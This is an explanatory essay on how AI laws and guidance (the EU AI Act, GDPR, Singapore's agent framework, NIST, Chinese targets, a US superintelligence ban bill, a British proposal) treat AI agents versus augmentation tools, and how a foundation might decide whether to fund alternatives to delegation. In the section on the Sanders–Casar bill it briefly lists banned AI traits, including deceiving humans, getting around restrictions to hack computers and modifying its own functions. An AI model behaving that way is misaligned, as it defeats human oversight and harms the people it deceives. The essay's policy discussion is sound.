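The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Such a system works out from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The definition covers chat assistants, which produce content, augmentation tools, which mostly produce recommendations, and agents, which make decisions.

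Lawmakers deliberately kept the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system broad. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, lists flexibility in the face of rapid technological change among the aims. The law firm CMS concludes in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* that the legislature committed itself only to the minimum. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) aren't binding and advise against applying the definition mechanically. The definition would not have to be rewritten if people stopped delegating to agents.

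The Commission has since stated, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that the Act does not define agents but that its existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". The guidance dates from about May 2026, when the law firm ECIJA reported it in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

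One part of the guidance does treat agents differently. General-purpose models carry extra duties if the Commission designates them as posing systemic risk, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it does so. A developer who trains a fairly small model to complete long tasks on its own might therefore face duties that the maker of a similar conversational model would not. This makes little difference to the leading labs, because the Act already presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

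### Oversight without approval

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can monitor them, understand and override their output, and stop them. The people overseeing a system also need to be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each result before it takes effect. The user might only need to be an observer, one of the five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with a log and an off-switch. So the article rules out delegating work that nobody can supervise, but largely allows it when somebody could supervise and mostly doesn't.

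The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) predates AI agents by years, but for some decisions it comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a human approval step. Since 2018, Article 22 has restricted decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

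The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox lists a new deadline of 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. According to *How does the EU AI Act apply to AI agents*, by the software company Sage IT, the European Parliament adopted the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

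The 16-month delay could have effects that outlast it, because Article 111 of the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. Every hiring agent that a company installs before then could therefore keep running under the old rules. AI products change often, so many may lose this exemption within a year or two, but firms would have a reason to avoid changing an old agent.

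### Guidance that starts from agents

Singapore has published what its digital ministry calls the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying AI agents responsibly (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The framework asks them to take four steps: assess risks and limit an agent's powers, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls, and train users (Human Resources Online, *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*).

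This is all sensible advice for a firm that has decided to use an agent, but one that is still deciding would need different advice, for example on which work its staff should keep doing themselves so they can judge the agent's results.

The American government's work on agents is also voluntary, but its purpose is more openly commercial. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to ensure that agents are "widely adopted with confidence", and it hopes to secure American dominance in the technology. NIST plans to produce guidelines, support open protocols and research ways for an agent to prove its identity. Some of this work would also help augmentation tools, which can use the same protocols. But if the guidelines succeed, a cautious hospital will find it easier to buy an agent, and there is no similar initiative to help it buy a tool that keeps its staff using their own skills.

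China's cabinet, the State Council, has gone further by issuing a guideline with numerical targets. The "penetration rate" of agents and new smart devices is to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms the 2027 target. The guideline is government policy and does not directly require private firms to use agents.

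It is also unclear what would count as success, because China has given no guidance on how to measure penetration, as the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out. If 72 of 100 similar firms each had an agent that did 5% of their work, penetration could be 72%, measured by firms, or less than 4%, measured by work. Because the target combines devices with agents, officials could even reach it mainly with new phones. The target is therefore close to useless as a measure of lock-in, but it gives local officials a reason to count agents rather than people who have become better at their jobs.

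### One vacancy, two products

The food bank's budget falls outside the AI Act's high-risk areas, so neither a budgeting agent nor a budgeting tool would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. Hiring is one of the high-risk areas. Suppose the food bank is in Ireland and 300 people apply to be its warehouse manager.

An employer with 300 job applications could give them to an agent, which reads them, rejects 280 applicants by email and arranges interviews with the other 20. Or a manager could score all 300 herself, then run an augmentation tool that points out where she has scored similar applicants very differently.

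Under the AI Act, the agent is a high-risk system. From December 2027, the maker of a new one has to manage its risks, document how it works, have it keep logs and design it for human oversight. The food bank has to put a competent person in charge and tell applicants that it uses the system. Because the agent writes to applicants, its maker also has to make clear to them that they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since August 2026, and the Commission's guidance on it mentions agents alongside chatbots, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

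The tool might be exempt from most of this under Article 6, which excludes some systems that only check a person's finished work. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that flags where a teacher has departed from her usual grading. But the exemption never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The tool has to process information about two applicants to tell whether they are similar, and a regulator could well call that profiling. Its maker would then have the same high-risk duties as the agent's maker, even though the manager had made every decision.

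Singapore's framework separates the two products more cleanly, because it applies only to agents:

| | Hiring agent | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes | Perhaps not, unless it profiles applicants |
| EU: telling people that they are dealing with AI | Yes, because it writes to applicants | Little to do, because only the manager uses it |
| Singapore: limits on what the system may do | Advised | Outside the framework |
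| Singapore: a person accountable at critical points | Advised, for example before a rejection | Outside the framework |

Some rules don't distinguish between the two products. Either would probably be illegal in the EU if it judged applicants' emotions from a video interview, and fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

As written, both texts demand less of tools than of agents. A small company that sells a tool might save the cost of a compliance department, but only if it can be sure it is exempt, and legal advice on a doubtful case is expensive. Compliance also helps an agent's maker reassure buyers. If a cautious board in Singapore asks whether the maker has followed the government's four steps, a maker that has done so can say yes, while a tool's maker has no official list to cite.

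### What Sanders and Casar would ban

The boldest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has no legal force.

The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models might already meet that definition. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced refers to systems that beat people in most domains. Both definitions also cover AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

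The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

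The most far-reaching part is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call between them describe five:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
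- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw today's leading models, since the sponsors have said that current AI can automate research and hack. That seems right for the first trait, at least by the sponsors' description. Reason also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

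The list would not directly favour augmentation, because none of its five traits concerns who does office work. Banning a model would remove both the augmentation tools and the agents that run on it, while an agent on a small enough model could keep operating.

It could do so indirectly, because a weak model is a bigger problem for agents than for augmentation tools. Suppose preparing a budget takes 50 steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, an agent that can't correct its own mistakes would produce a flawless budget about 60% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, this falls to 8%. A manager who uses a tool and checks every step would typically have to fix two or three mistakes with the weaker model, instead of one at most, but she would still finish the budget. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

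Another bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer to the paradigm itself because it describes superintelligence partly by its ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying advanced AI without taking part in a federal testing programme. That fine hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue that intends to comply anyway, but it could deter a small company that isn't sure whether the law applies to it.

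Lawmakers can limit that problem by writing thresholds into the definitions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as separate terms in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that is also not law. If the heavier duties applied only to the large developers, newcomers would have less to fear.

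Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Sanders and Casar's bill was unlikely to pass in September's Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone and thinks it could attract some Republicans. Such a bill would have better prospects but almost no effect on how a food bank or an insurance office uses AI.

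### The British call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The guardrail most relevant to delegation is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

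This is a proposal for an agreement that nobody has drafted yet. It also sets a low bar for everyday work, since a manager could meet it by being able to read her agent's log and switch the agent off, even if she no longer knew enough to notice its errors. If the agreement required countries to show that the people in charge could detect errors, for example by testing them with planted mistakes, it would put pressure on firms to keep their staff in practice.

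Burnham seems instead to have been worried about losing control of AI development, as Sanders and Casar are. In the transcript of the parliamentary hearing (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he quotes a letter from the government's AI Security Institute about companies that use AI to build their next models.

A bill to ban superintelligence is before the British Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

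### Counting laws

Unlike most other signs of lock-in, legal texts are public and dated, but they lag behind the technology. Companies had been promoting agents since late 2024, while Singapore's framework appeared in January 2026 and the Commission's explanation around May. Anyone relying on the law to mention agents would have learned about them more than a year late.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Names agents? |
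|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 | No |
| European Commission's answers on agents | Guidance, still preliminary | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Yes |
| NIST's agent initiative | Voluntary guidelines and research | Yes |
| China's 70% and 90% | Government targets | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposal | Lists dangerous capabilities instead |
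| Manchester Compact | Proposal | No |

The simplest measure is the number of binding texts that name agents, which is zero in this table. A wider search that included American states and other countries might find some, and a researcher could repeat it every six months. The researcher would need to split the total by what each text does, because otherwise a law requiring firms to use agents would count the same as a law banning them.

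A more informative indicator would be the smallest role the law lets a person play in a given task. For hiring in the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act alone might allow a person who only observes, but the GDPR often requires someone with a real say in the decision. If lawmakers replaced duties to approve with duties to monitor, it would become easier to delegate more to AI, even if the laws never used the word "agent".

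Compliance deadlines show when firms will have to spend money, and changes to them show whether the pressure is for earlier or later enforcement. The EU postponed its deadline for high-risk AI systems because companies and authorities weren't ready. If it did so again in 2027, more systems would come onto the market before the duties began.

The time it takes to amend a law is the closest measure of how hard the law is to reverse. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, but the delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 was adopted in a little over seven months. European law can evidently change fast when most of the industry wants it to. A change that the industry opposed could take far longer, so a researcher should record how long each amendment took and who supported it.

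Changes to a law are easiest to request when its review clauses come due. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, and it must report on the whole Act by August 2029. A review does not require any changes, but a law without one is probably harder to reopen.

A challenger's cost of complying with the law is harder to find in the texts. A funder could ask the same law firm each year what it would charge to get the hiring agent and the hiring tool ready for sale in the EU. If the tool cost $150,000 and the agent $400,000, the law would give the alternative a modest advantage. If the tool's cost rose to $400,000 because regulators decided it profiles applicants, that advantage would disappear even if the Act hadn't changed.

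### Does law close the contest or reopen it?

The only binding text in the table leaves room for every paradigm, and the guidance is so far voluntary and less than a year old in most cases. The guidance could still plausibly help lock in agents. Once governments have published checklists for agents, auditors learn to use them, firms hire staff to complete them and insurers may ask to see them. Buyers may then see an agent as a safer purchase than something no official has described.

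The opposite view is that law is the most likely source of the outside pressure a locked-in market needs to change, because it can make every employer change at once. Article 22 of the GDPR shows that lawmakers are willing to keep a person involved in some decisions even when full automation would be cheaper.

A legislature has to want to push for change. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's condition for breaking out of lock-in was that politics select on its own grounds, and much of the recent record looks like politics following the market. The EU gave companies more time, NIST is working to get agents adopted, and the G20's Carolina Principles of September 2026 advise against creating new AI regulators, according to Forkast. The politicians who do want to push are mostly trying to prevent a catastrophe, and they could succeed completely while leaving delegation as the normal way to use AI.

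A law aimed at the paradigm would have to treat delegation and augmentation differently. It might, for example, require employers to write down their own view of each job applicant before seeing the system's. Neither the reported contents of Sanders and Casar's bill nor the four British guardrails include such a rule. At five minutes per application, the food bank manager would need 25 hours to follow it for 300 applications, and if nobody checked, she could enter scores without reading them.

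## How a funder could turn the signs into a decision

A foundation considering whether to contest delegation has to compare that with the best other use of its money. The table gives the latest reading of each sign of lock-in and its result on the four tests: whether it is specific to agents, tracks the cost of reversal, changes before lock-in, and comes from a source with no stake in the answer. The last two columns list proposed values at which a foundation with about $30 million could treat the window as closing or closed.

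| Sign | Latest reading | Agents only? | Cost of reversal? | Early? | No stake? | Proposal for "closing" | Proposal for "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount at which a firm about to buy an agent takes an augmentation tool instead | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | If researchers run it | Half of firms want over 30% off | Half refuse the tool even if it is free |
| New training environments that reward the user's own understanding or decisions | None | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, suppliers report it | Under 5% | Under 1% for two years |
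| Spending on training environments | Wing VC: tens of millions of dollars a year at Anthropic | Mostly | No | Yes | No | None | None |
| MCP downloads | Soria Parra and Delimarsky: over 700 million in 30 days | No | No | Yes | No | None | None |
| Old MCP features still in place after their notice runs out | First removals possible in July 2027 | No | Partly | No | Yes, anyone can check | All three remain in July 2029 | None |
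| Extra hours a year to keep a tool working, compared with an agent | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the funder runs it | 100 | 1,000 |
| Organisations scaling agents | Tinkoff and colleagues: 40% of large ones, 22% of smaller ones | Yes | No | Yes | No | None | None |
| Organisations with agents that let some software changes through unreviewed | VentureBeat: 32% | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Over 50% for a year | None |
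| Junior share of technical staff | Anthropic: 14%, down from 21% | No | Yes | Yes | No | A third below similar firms with few agents | Two thirds below for five years |
| Time a firm needs to return to its old process | None | Yes | Yes | Partly | If researchers run it | Over six months at half of heavy users | Over two years at half of heavy users |
| Chats with Claude that count as augmentation | Anthropic: 53% | Partly | No | Yes | No | None | None |
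| Delegators who keep a tool after a month's training, beyond the untrained group | None | Yes | Yes | Partly | If researchers run it | Under 10 in 100 | Under 2 in 100 |
| Smallest role EU law lets a person play in hiring | Often a real say in the decision | No | Yes | No | Yes | A bill would require only monitoring | The law requires only monitoring |

These thresholds are all proposals in round numbers, and no earlier contest between technologies offers a way to check them. Four of the best-known signs have no threshold, because no number of downloads would show that people could no longer do without agents. The five signs that have not yet been measured would be better evidence, and a foundation could pay researchers to measure most of them within a year.

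If hardly any delegators keep the tool, whether because they have lost skill or because they have made an informed choice, the foundation would gain little from promoting it unless longer training changes their minds.

### The arithmetic of one grant

Suppose, with invented figures, that contesting delegation has a 5% chance of success if the window is open and a 0.5% chance if it is closed. Success is worth 100, and the best other grant is worth 2. If p is the probability that the window is open, the value of contesting is:

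100 × [0.05 × p + 0.005 × (1 − p)] = 0.5 + 4.5 × p

Contesting is worth more than 2 when p is above one third. At 60% it is worth 3.2, so a foundation that starts there should contest.

Now suppose researchers run trial weeks without agents, and most firms that use agents heavily finish less than half of their usual work. The foundation thinks this would happen in 80% of closed markets and 40% of open ones. Its estimate of the chance that the window is open falls from 60% to (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 43%. A second independent sign that is also twice as likely in a closed market lowers the estimate to 27%.

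| | Chance that the window is open | Value of contesting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 3.2 | Contest |
| After one sign | 43% | 2.4 | Contest |
| After two independent signs | 27% | 1.7 | The other grant |

But the second sign might be that the same firms say they would need a year to return to their old process. If they did badly in the trial week because their experienced staff had left, they need a year for the same reason. The foundation already accounted for the lost staff when it lowered its estimate from 60% to 43%. If it counted them again, it would turn down a grant worth 2.4 for one worth 2.

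Signs can also overlap only partly. In this example, the second sign should reverse the decision only if, among firms that failed the trial week, it was still at least 1.5 times as likely in a closed market as in an open one.

A funder could easily count the same evidence on MCP twice. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which its publisher updates monthly, counted about 656 million downloads in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. This roughly matches the maintainers' 700 million, but both counts come from public software registries, so they amount to one sign. That sign is also weak, because downloads would probably have soared whether or not anyone could still leave agents. A sign that is equally likely in both cases should leave the foundation's estimate at 60%.

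The result depends at least as much on the chance of success, which nobody has measured. If that chance in an open market is 2.5% instead of 5%, contesting is worthwhile only if the foundation is at least 75% sure that the window is open. If it is only 60% sure, it should choose the other grant, even if it has seen no signs of lock-in. A foundation should therefore examine its plan for winning as carefully as it examines whether the market is still open.

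### Four views of the window

Some people who work on agent standards write as if the contest were over. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) presents the July revision of MCP as making agents ready for the Fortune 500. In the maintainers' anniversary post, Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation calls MCP servers "part of the fabric of the agentic internet". Neither writer discusses what a foundation should do, but a foundation that agreed with them would have good reason to improve agents instead.

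An improvement to agents helps people who already delegate, without requiring them to switch to anything. Suppose such a grant had a 30% chance of a gain worth 10. Its expected value would be 3, and contesting would be better only if the chance of an open window was above 56%. There is plenty of such work to fund. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* mostly lists projects to protect human judgement, but it includes a program that flags when a chain of agents drifts from the user's priorities. Another project tests whether agents can tell a decision about values from a routine one.

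The weakness of this view is that its evidence is mostly about how widely people use agents. Better agents also give the next firm another reason to delegate, so a foundation that gave up on the contest because of this evidence could help cause a lock-in that was still avoidable.

The survey by Tinkoff and colleagues is more encouraging for challengers. Among respondents from smaller organisations, 41% reported no use of agents. The products are also new. Soria Parra and Delimarsky mention that the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the 3D program Cinema 4D gained built-in MCP servers only in September 2026. Some of these connections leave the work with the person. The one for Blender, another 3D program, can help an artist understand how a scene fits together or suggest clearer names for its parts while she continues designing it.

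Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in a lecture that what to build with AI is becoming the pressing question. He wants AI to work like a good partner in a philosophical discussion, whose questions may change your view but leave it your own. He fears the alternative is "autocomplete for life", in which people get more done but no longer make their own judgments.

Koralus also gives a reason to think time is short. He says people will increasingly use AI to stay competitive, and that they often get better results by stating a broad goal than by directing each step. The fact that the products are new is less reassuring than it seems, because a firm that can easily replace its agent may well choose another agent.

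On a third view, the window closes and then reopens with each jump in capability. David's example of microwave transmission, which undermined a locked-in system of telephone regulation, supports this view. The mouse is another example. Douglas Engelbart demonstrated it in 1968, but it reached a mass market only after 1984, when affordable computers had become powerful enough to use it. In AI, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno found that people's habits of wording requests became less fixed when they moved to GPT-4.

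A foundation that believed this would pay a small team to keep a tool ready and launch it whenever a much better model came out. If each launch had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three launches succeeded would be about 14%. But in Huang and Vishnoi's model, a stronger AI system makes people more likely to delegate work entirely instead of doing it themselves, so the chance of success might fall with each launch. The team would also have to launch quickly, because firms may choose their new arrangements within a few months of a release.

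Finally, a foundation might conclude that the signs can't settle the matter and that it would learn more from cheap trials. Collingridge, who thought prediction hopeless, would have agreed. The figures for training environments support this conclusion, since the sum Epoch AI cites for Anthropic is many times Wing VC's estimate, and a foundation could not base a decision on numbers that far apart.

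The closest existing match to this approach is the small-grants programme described in Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!*, though the institute justifies it by the need for speed. Applicants need no credentials, hear back in about four weeks, and then have 90 days to produce something.

Cheap trials are a much better test of the tool than of the market. A food bank manager may love a budgeting tool that cost $10,000 to build, but that is weak evidence that ten thousand firms would drop their agents for it. Most such tools would fail to spread whether or not the current interaction paradigm was locked in.

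### Who pays for augmentation tools

The Cosmos Institute, an American non-profit, is the closest match. Half of the 80 projects in its latest and largest group belong to a track on human autonomy. One is a laboratory notebook that prompts scientists for their own judgement before it shows an AI system's interpretation. A project in the track on truth-seeking would train models to reward improvements in users' understanding, which the usual training environments leave out. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, is a partner in that track.

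At $10,000 each, the 80 grants would cost $800,000 in total. Snorkel AI, which sells training data and environments to AI labs, raised over 400 times as much in a single round in September, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. According to 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, the company's annualised revenue had risen from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year.

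Other funders give larger sums for less closely related work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, which closed in February 2026, offered money for tools that help people reason, such as programs that check facts or analyse arguments. It also covered models that make forecasts themselves, which is closer to delegation. Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid people to start building tools for reasoning and coordination. The Foresight Institute supports cognitive augmentation alongside longevity research and nanotechnology, according to the grants site fundsforNGOs. The Sloan Foundation (2026) is paying the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to try out AI workflows that help groups solve complex problems.

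The largest pool is Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that plans more than $500 million in new investments over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. It covers the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, so augmentation tools would have to compete with many other causes. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the coalition's first round of grants.

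| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cosmos Institute | $1,000 to $10,000 or more for each 90-day project |
| FIRE and Cosmos Institute | $1 million for a programme on truth-seeking AI |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,000 to $50,000 a person for 12 weeks in 2025 |
| Foresight Institute | $10,000 to $100,000 a grant, about $3 million a year in all |
| Sloan Foundation | $100,000 for the Brookings pilot |
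| Open Philanthropy | $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years |
| Humanity AI | $8 million granted in May 2026, with $10 million more for an open call |

These sums are enough for prototypes and good experiments, but only Humanity AI's pool is large enough to fund an attempt to change how a whole profession works.

### Paying in stages

A foundation doesn't have to choose between a $10,000 prototype and a $10 million campaign. It can pay for a small first stage, measure the result, and release the next payment only if the result passes a level that it set beforehand. This level is called a stopping rule. For a tool that helps managers prepare budgets, the plan might look like this:

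| Stage | Cost | Go on only if |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tool and try it with 200 managers who delegate, half of them after a month's training | $0.5 million | At least 15 more in every 100 trained managers keep using it |
| Offer it to 50 firms that are about to buy an agent | $2.5 million | At least 10 take it for a discount of 30% or less |
| Pay for discounts and training across the profession | $7.5 million | New firms begin to choose it at full price |

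The first stage can make a contest worth funding even if it initially looked worse than the alternative. For the foundation that had lowered its estimate of the chance of an open window to 27%, contesting was worth 1.7 and the other grant 2. If the tool would pass the trial with the managers 80% of the time when the window is open and 30% of the time when it is closed, its overall chance of passing is 44%. A pass would raise the chance of an open window to 50% and the value of contesting to 2.75. If the tool fails, the foundation makes the other grant instead.

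On average, the plan is worth 0.44 × 2.75 + 0.56 × 2, or about 2.3. The trial costs a twentieth of a $10 million grant, which takes away 0.1 and leaves 2.2. That is better than contesting at once or never contesting.

But a trial is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the tool would pass 60% of the time in an open market and 50% in a closed one, a pass would raise the chance of an open window only from 27% to 31%. That is still less than a third, so the foundation would make the other grant whatever the result, and would have wasted the $500,000 it spent on the trial.

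The same reasoning limits how much to spend on measuring the signs. If a foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that the window is open, finding out for certain would raise the value of its choice from 3.2 to 3.8. If the other grant costs $10 million and is worth 2, that gain of 0.6 is worth about $3 million. The foundation should spend less than that, because no real measurement is certain.

Stopping rules are hard to follow. After two years, the grantee will have a good explanation for why only eight managers in 100 kept the tool, and the programme officer who chose the grantee will want to believe it. The foundation should therefore publish the threshold in advance and ask someone outside the project to take the measurement. It could make exceptions for unforeseeable events, such as an AI company withdrawing an interface the tool needs.

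Staging is also risky. In Arthur's model, a challenger that runs out of money too early loses its progress. The first two stages can be small because their purpose is to learn. The last stage needs enough money to finish, so the foundation should not start it until it has all of that money.

### Waiting a year

A foundation might reasonably hold its money and check the signs again in a year, because better evidence is coming. MCP's maintainers can start removing old features in July 2027, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems are due to take effect that December. A tool designed around today's models may also need rebuilding by then.

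The risk of waiting is that the window closes in the meantime. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that the window is open, and would know for certain after a year. If an open window had a 25% chance of closing during that year, waiting would be worth 3.35, slightly more than the 3.2 from contesting now. Waiting stops being the better option once the chance of closing reaches a third.

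Real evidence would be much less clear. If the foundation learned only as much as it would from the trial with the managers, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of the window closing within the year was below about 3.5%. With agents spreading so quickly, it would be hard to be that sure the window will stay open. The foundation could run the trial during the year, which would give it both the evidence and a working tool. It makes more sense to hold back the $7.5 million than the $500,000.

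### When "too late" makes itself true

The chance of success also depends on what other funders do. Suppose that contesting delegation costs $20 million and ten foundations could each give $3 million, so at least seven must contribute. If a respected analyst announces that it is too late and four foundations withdraw, the other six can give only $18 million and the contest fails. The analyst appears to have been right, even though the ten foundations had enough money before the announcement.

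This can happen even if all four act sensibly. Each may doubt the analyst but expect the others to believe the announcement, and a foundation that expects to be the only one left funding an underfunded contest is right to leave. Engineers choosing a job and investors choosing a start-up could reason the same way, and then the companies that might have made money from an alternative would never start.

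An analyst who kept quiet would do no better, because the foundations would lose their money if the market really had closed. It would help if the analyst published the readings and the sum a challenger would need, without a verdict on whether the market has closed. If ten foundations knew that the contest would cost $20 million, for example, they could see that they can afford it together. They could then make conditional pledges, which nobody pays until the total reaches $20 million. A pooled fund such as Humanity AI could hold the pledges.

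### Readings from people with a stake

A seller's stake can distort a reading even if every figure is correct. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 MCP servers, a total that a seller could truthfully advertise. But 68% of them have no package whose downloads could be counted, and ten servers account for about 65% of the installs that could be measured.

Surveys of firms have a similar problem, because the people who answer are often the people who decided to buy. About 72% of McKinsey's respondents who use AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers. Of those executives and senior managers, 31% reported that AI had caused them a strain such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 47% of middle managers and other employees. If McKinsey asked executives how long their firms would need to go back to the old process, they might be too optimistic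 for the same reason.

People seeking money to contest delegation also have a stake. The Cosmos Institute's announcements mention grantees who founded companies, published papers or took a learning app to second place on Product Hunt, a site that ranks new products. These are real achievements, but a list of successes leaves out any tools that people tried once and dropped.

A foundation can allow for such interests by asking how likely the source was to publish the same thing anyway. Suppose a seller of agents would announce strong growth 90% of the time in a closed market and 85% of the time in an open one. A foundation that put the chance of an open market at 60% should lower it to 59% after the announcement. Results that go against the source's interest, such as a grantee's report that its own tool failed, deserve more weight.

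Paying for the measurements separately, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result, is safer still. 張 reports that Snorkel has promised $3 million in grants for open datasets, benchmarks and ways to evaluate AI. A researcher could apply for some of it to build a public test of whether a model leaves its users better able to do the work themselves. But Snorkel sells training environments to the labs whose models would be tested, so a foundation that planned to rely on the scores should pay a second team to check them.
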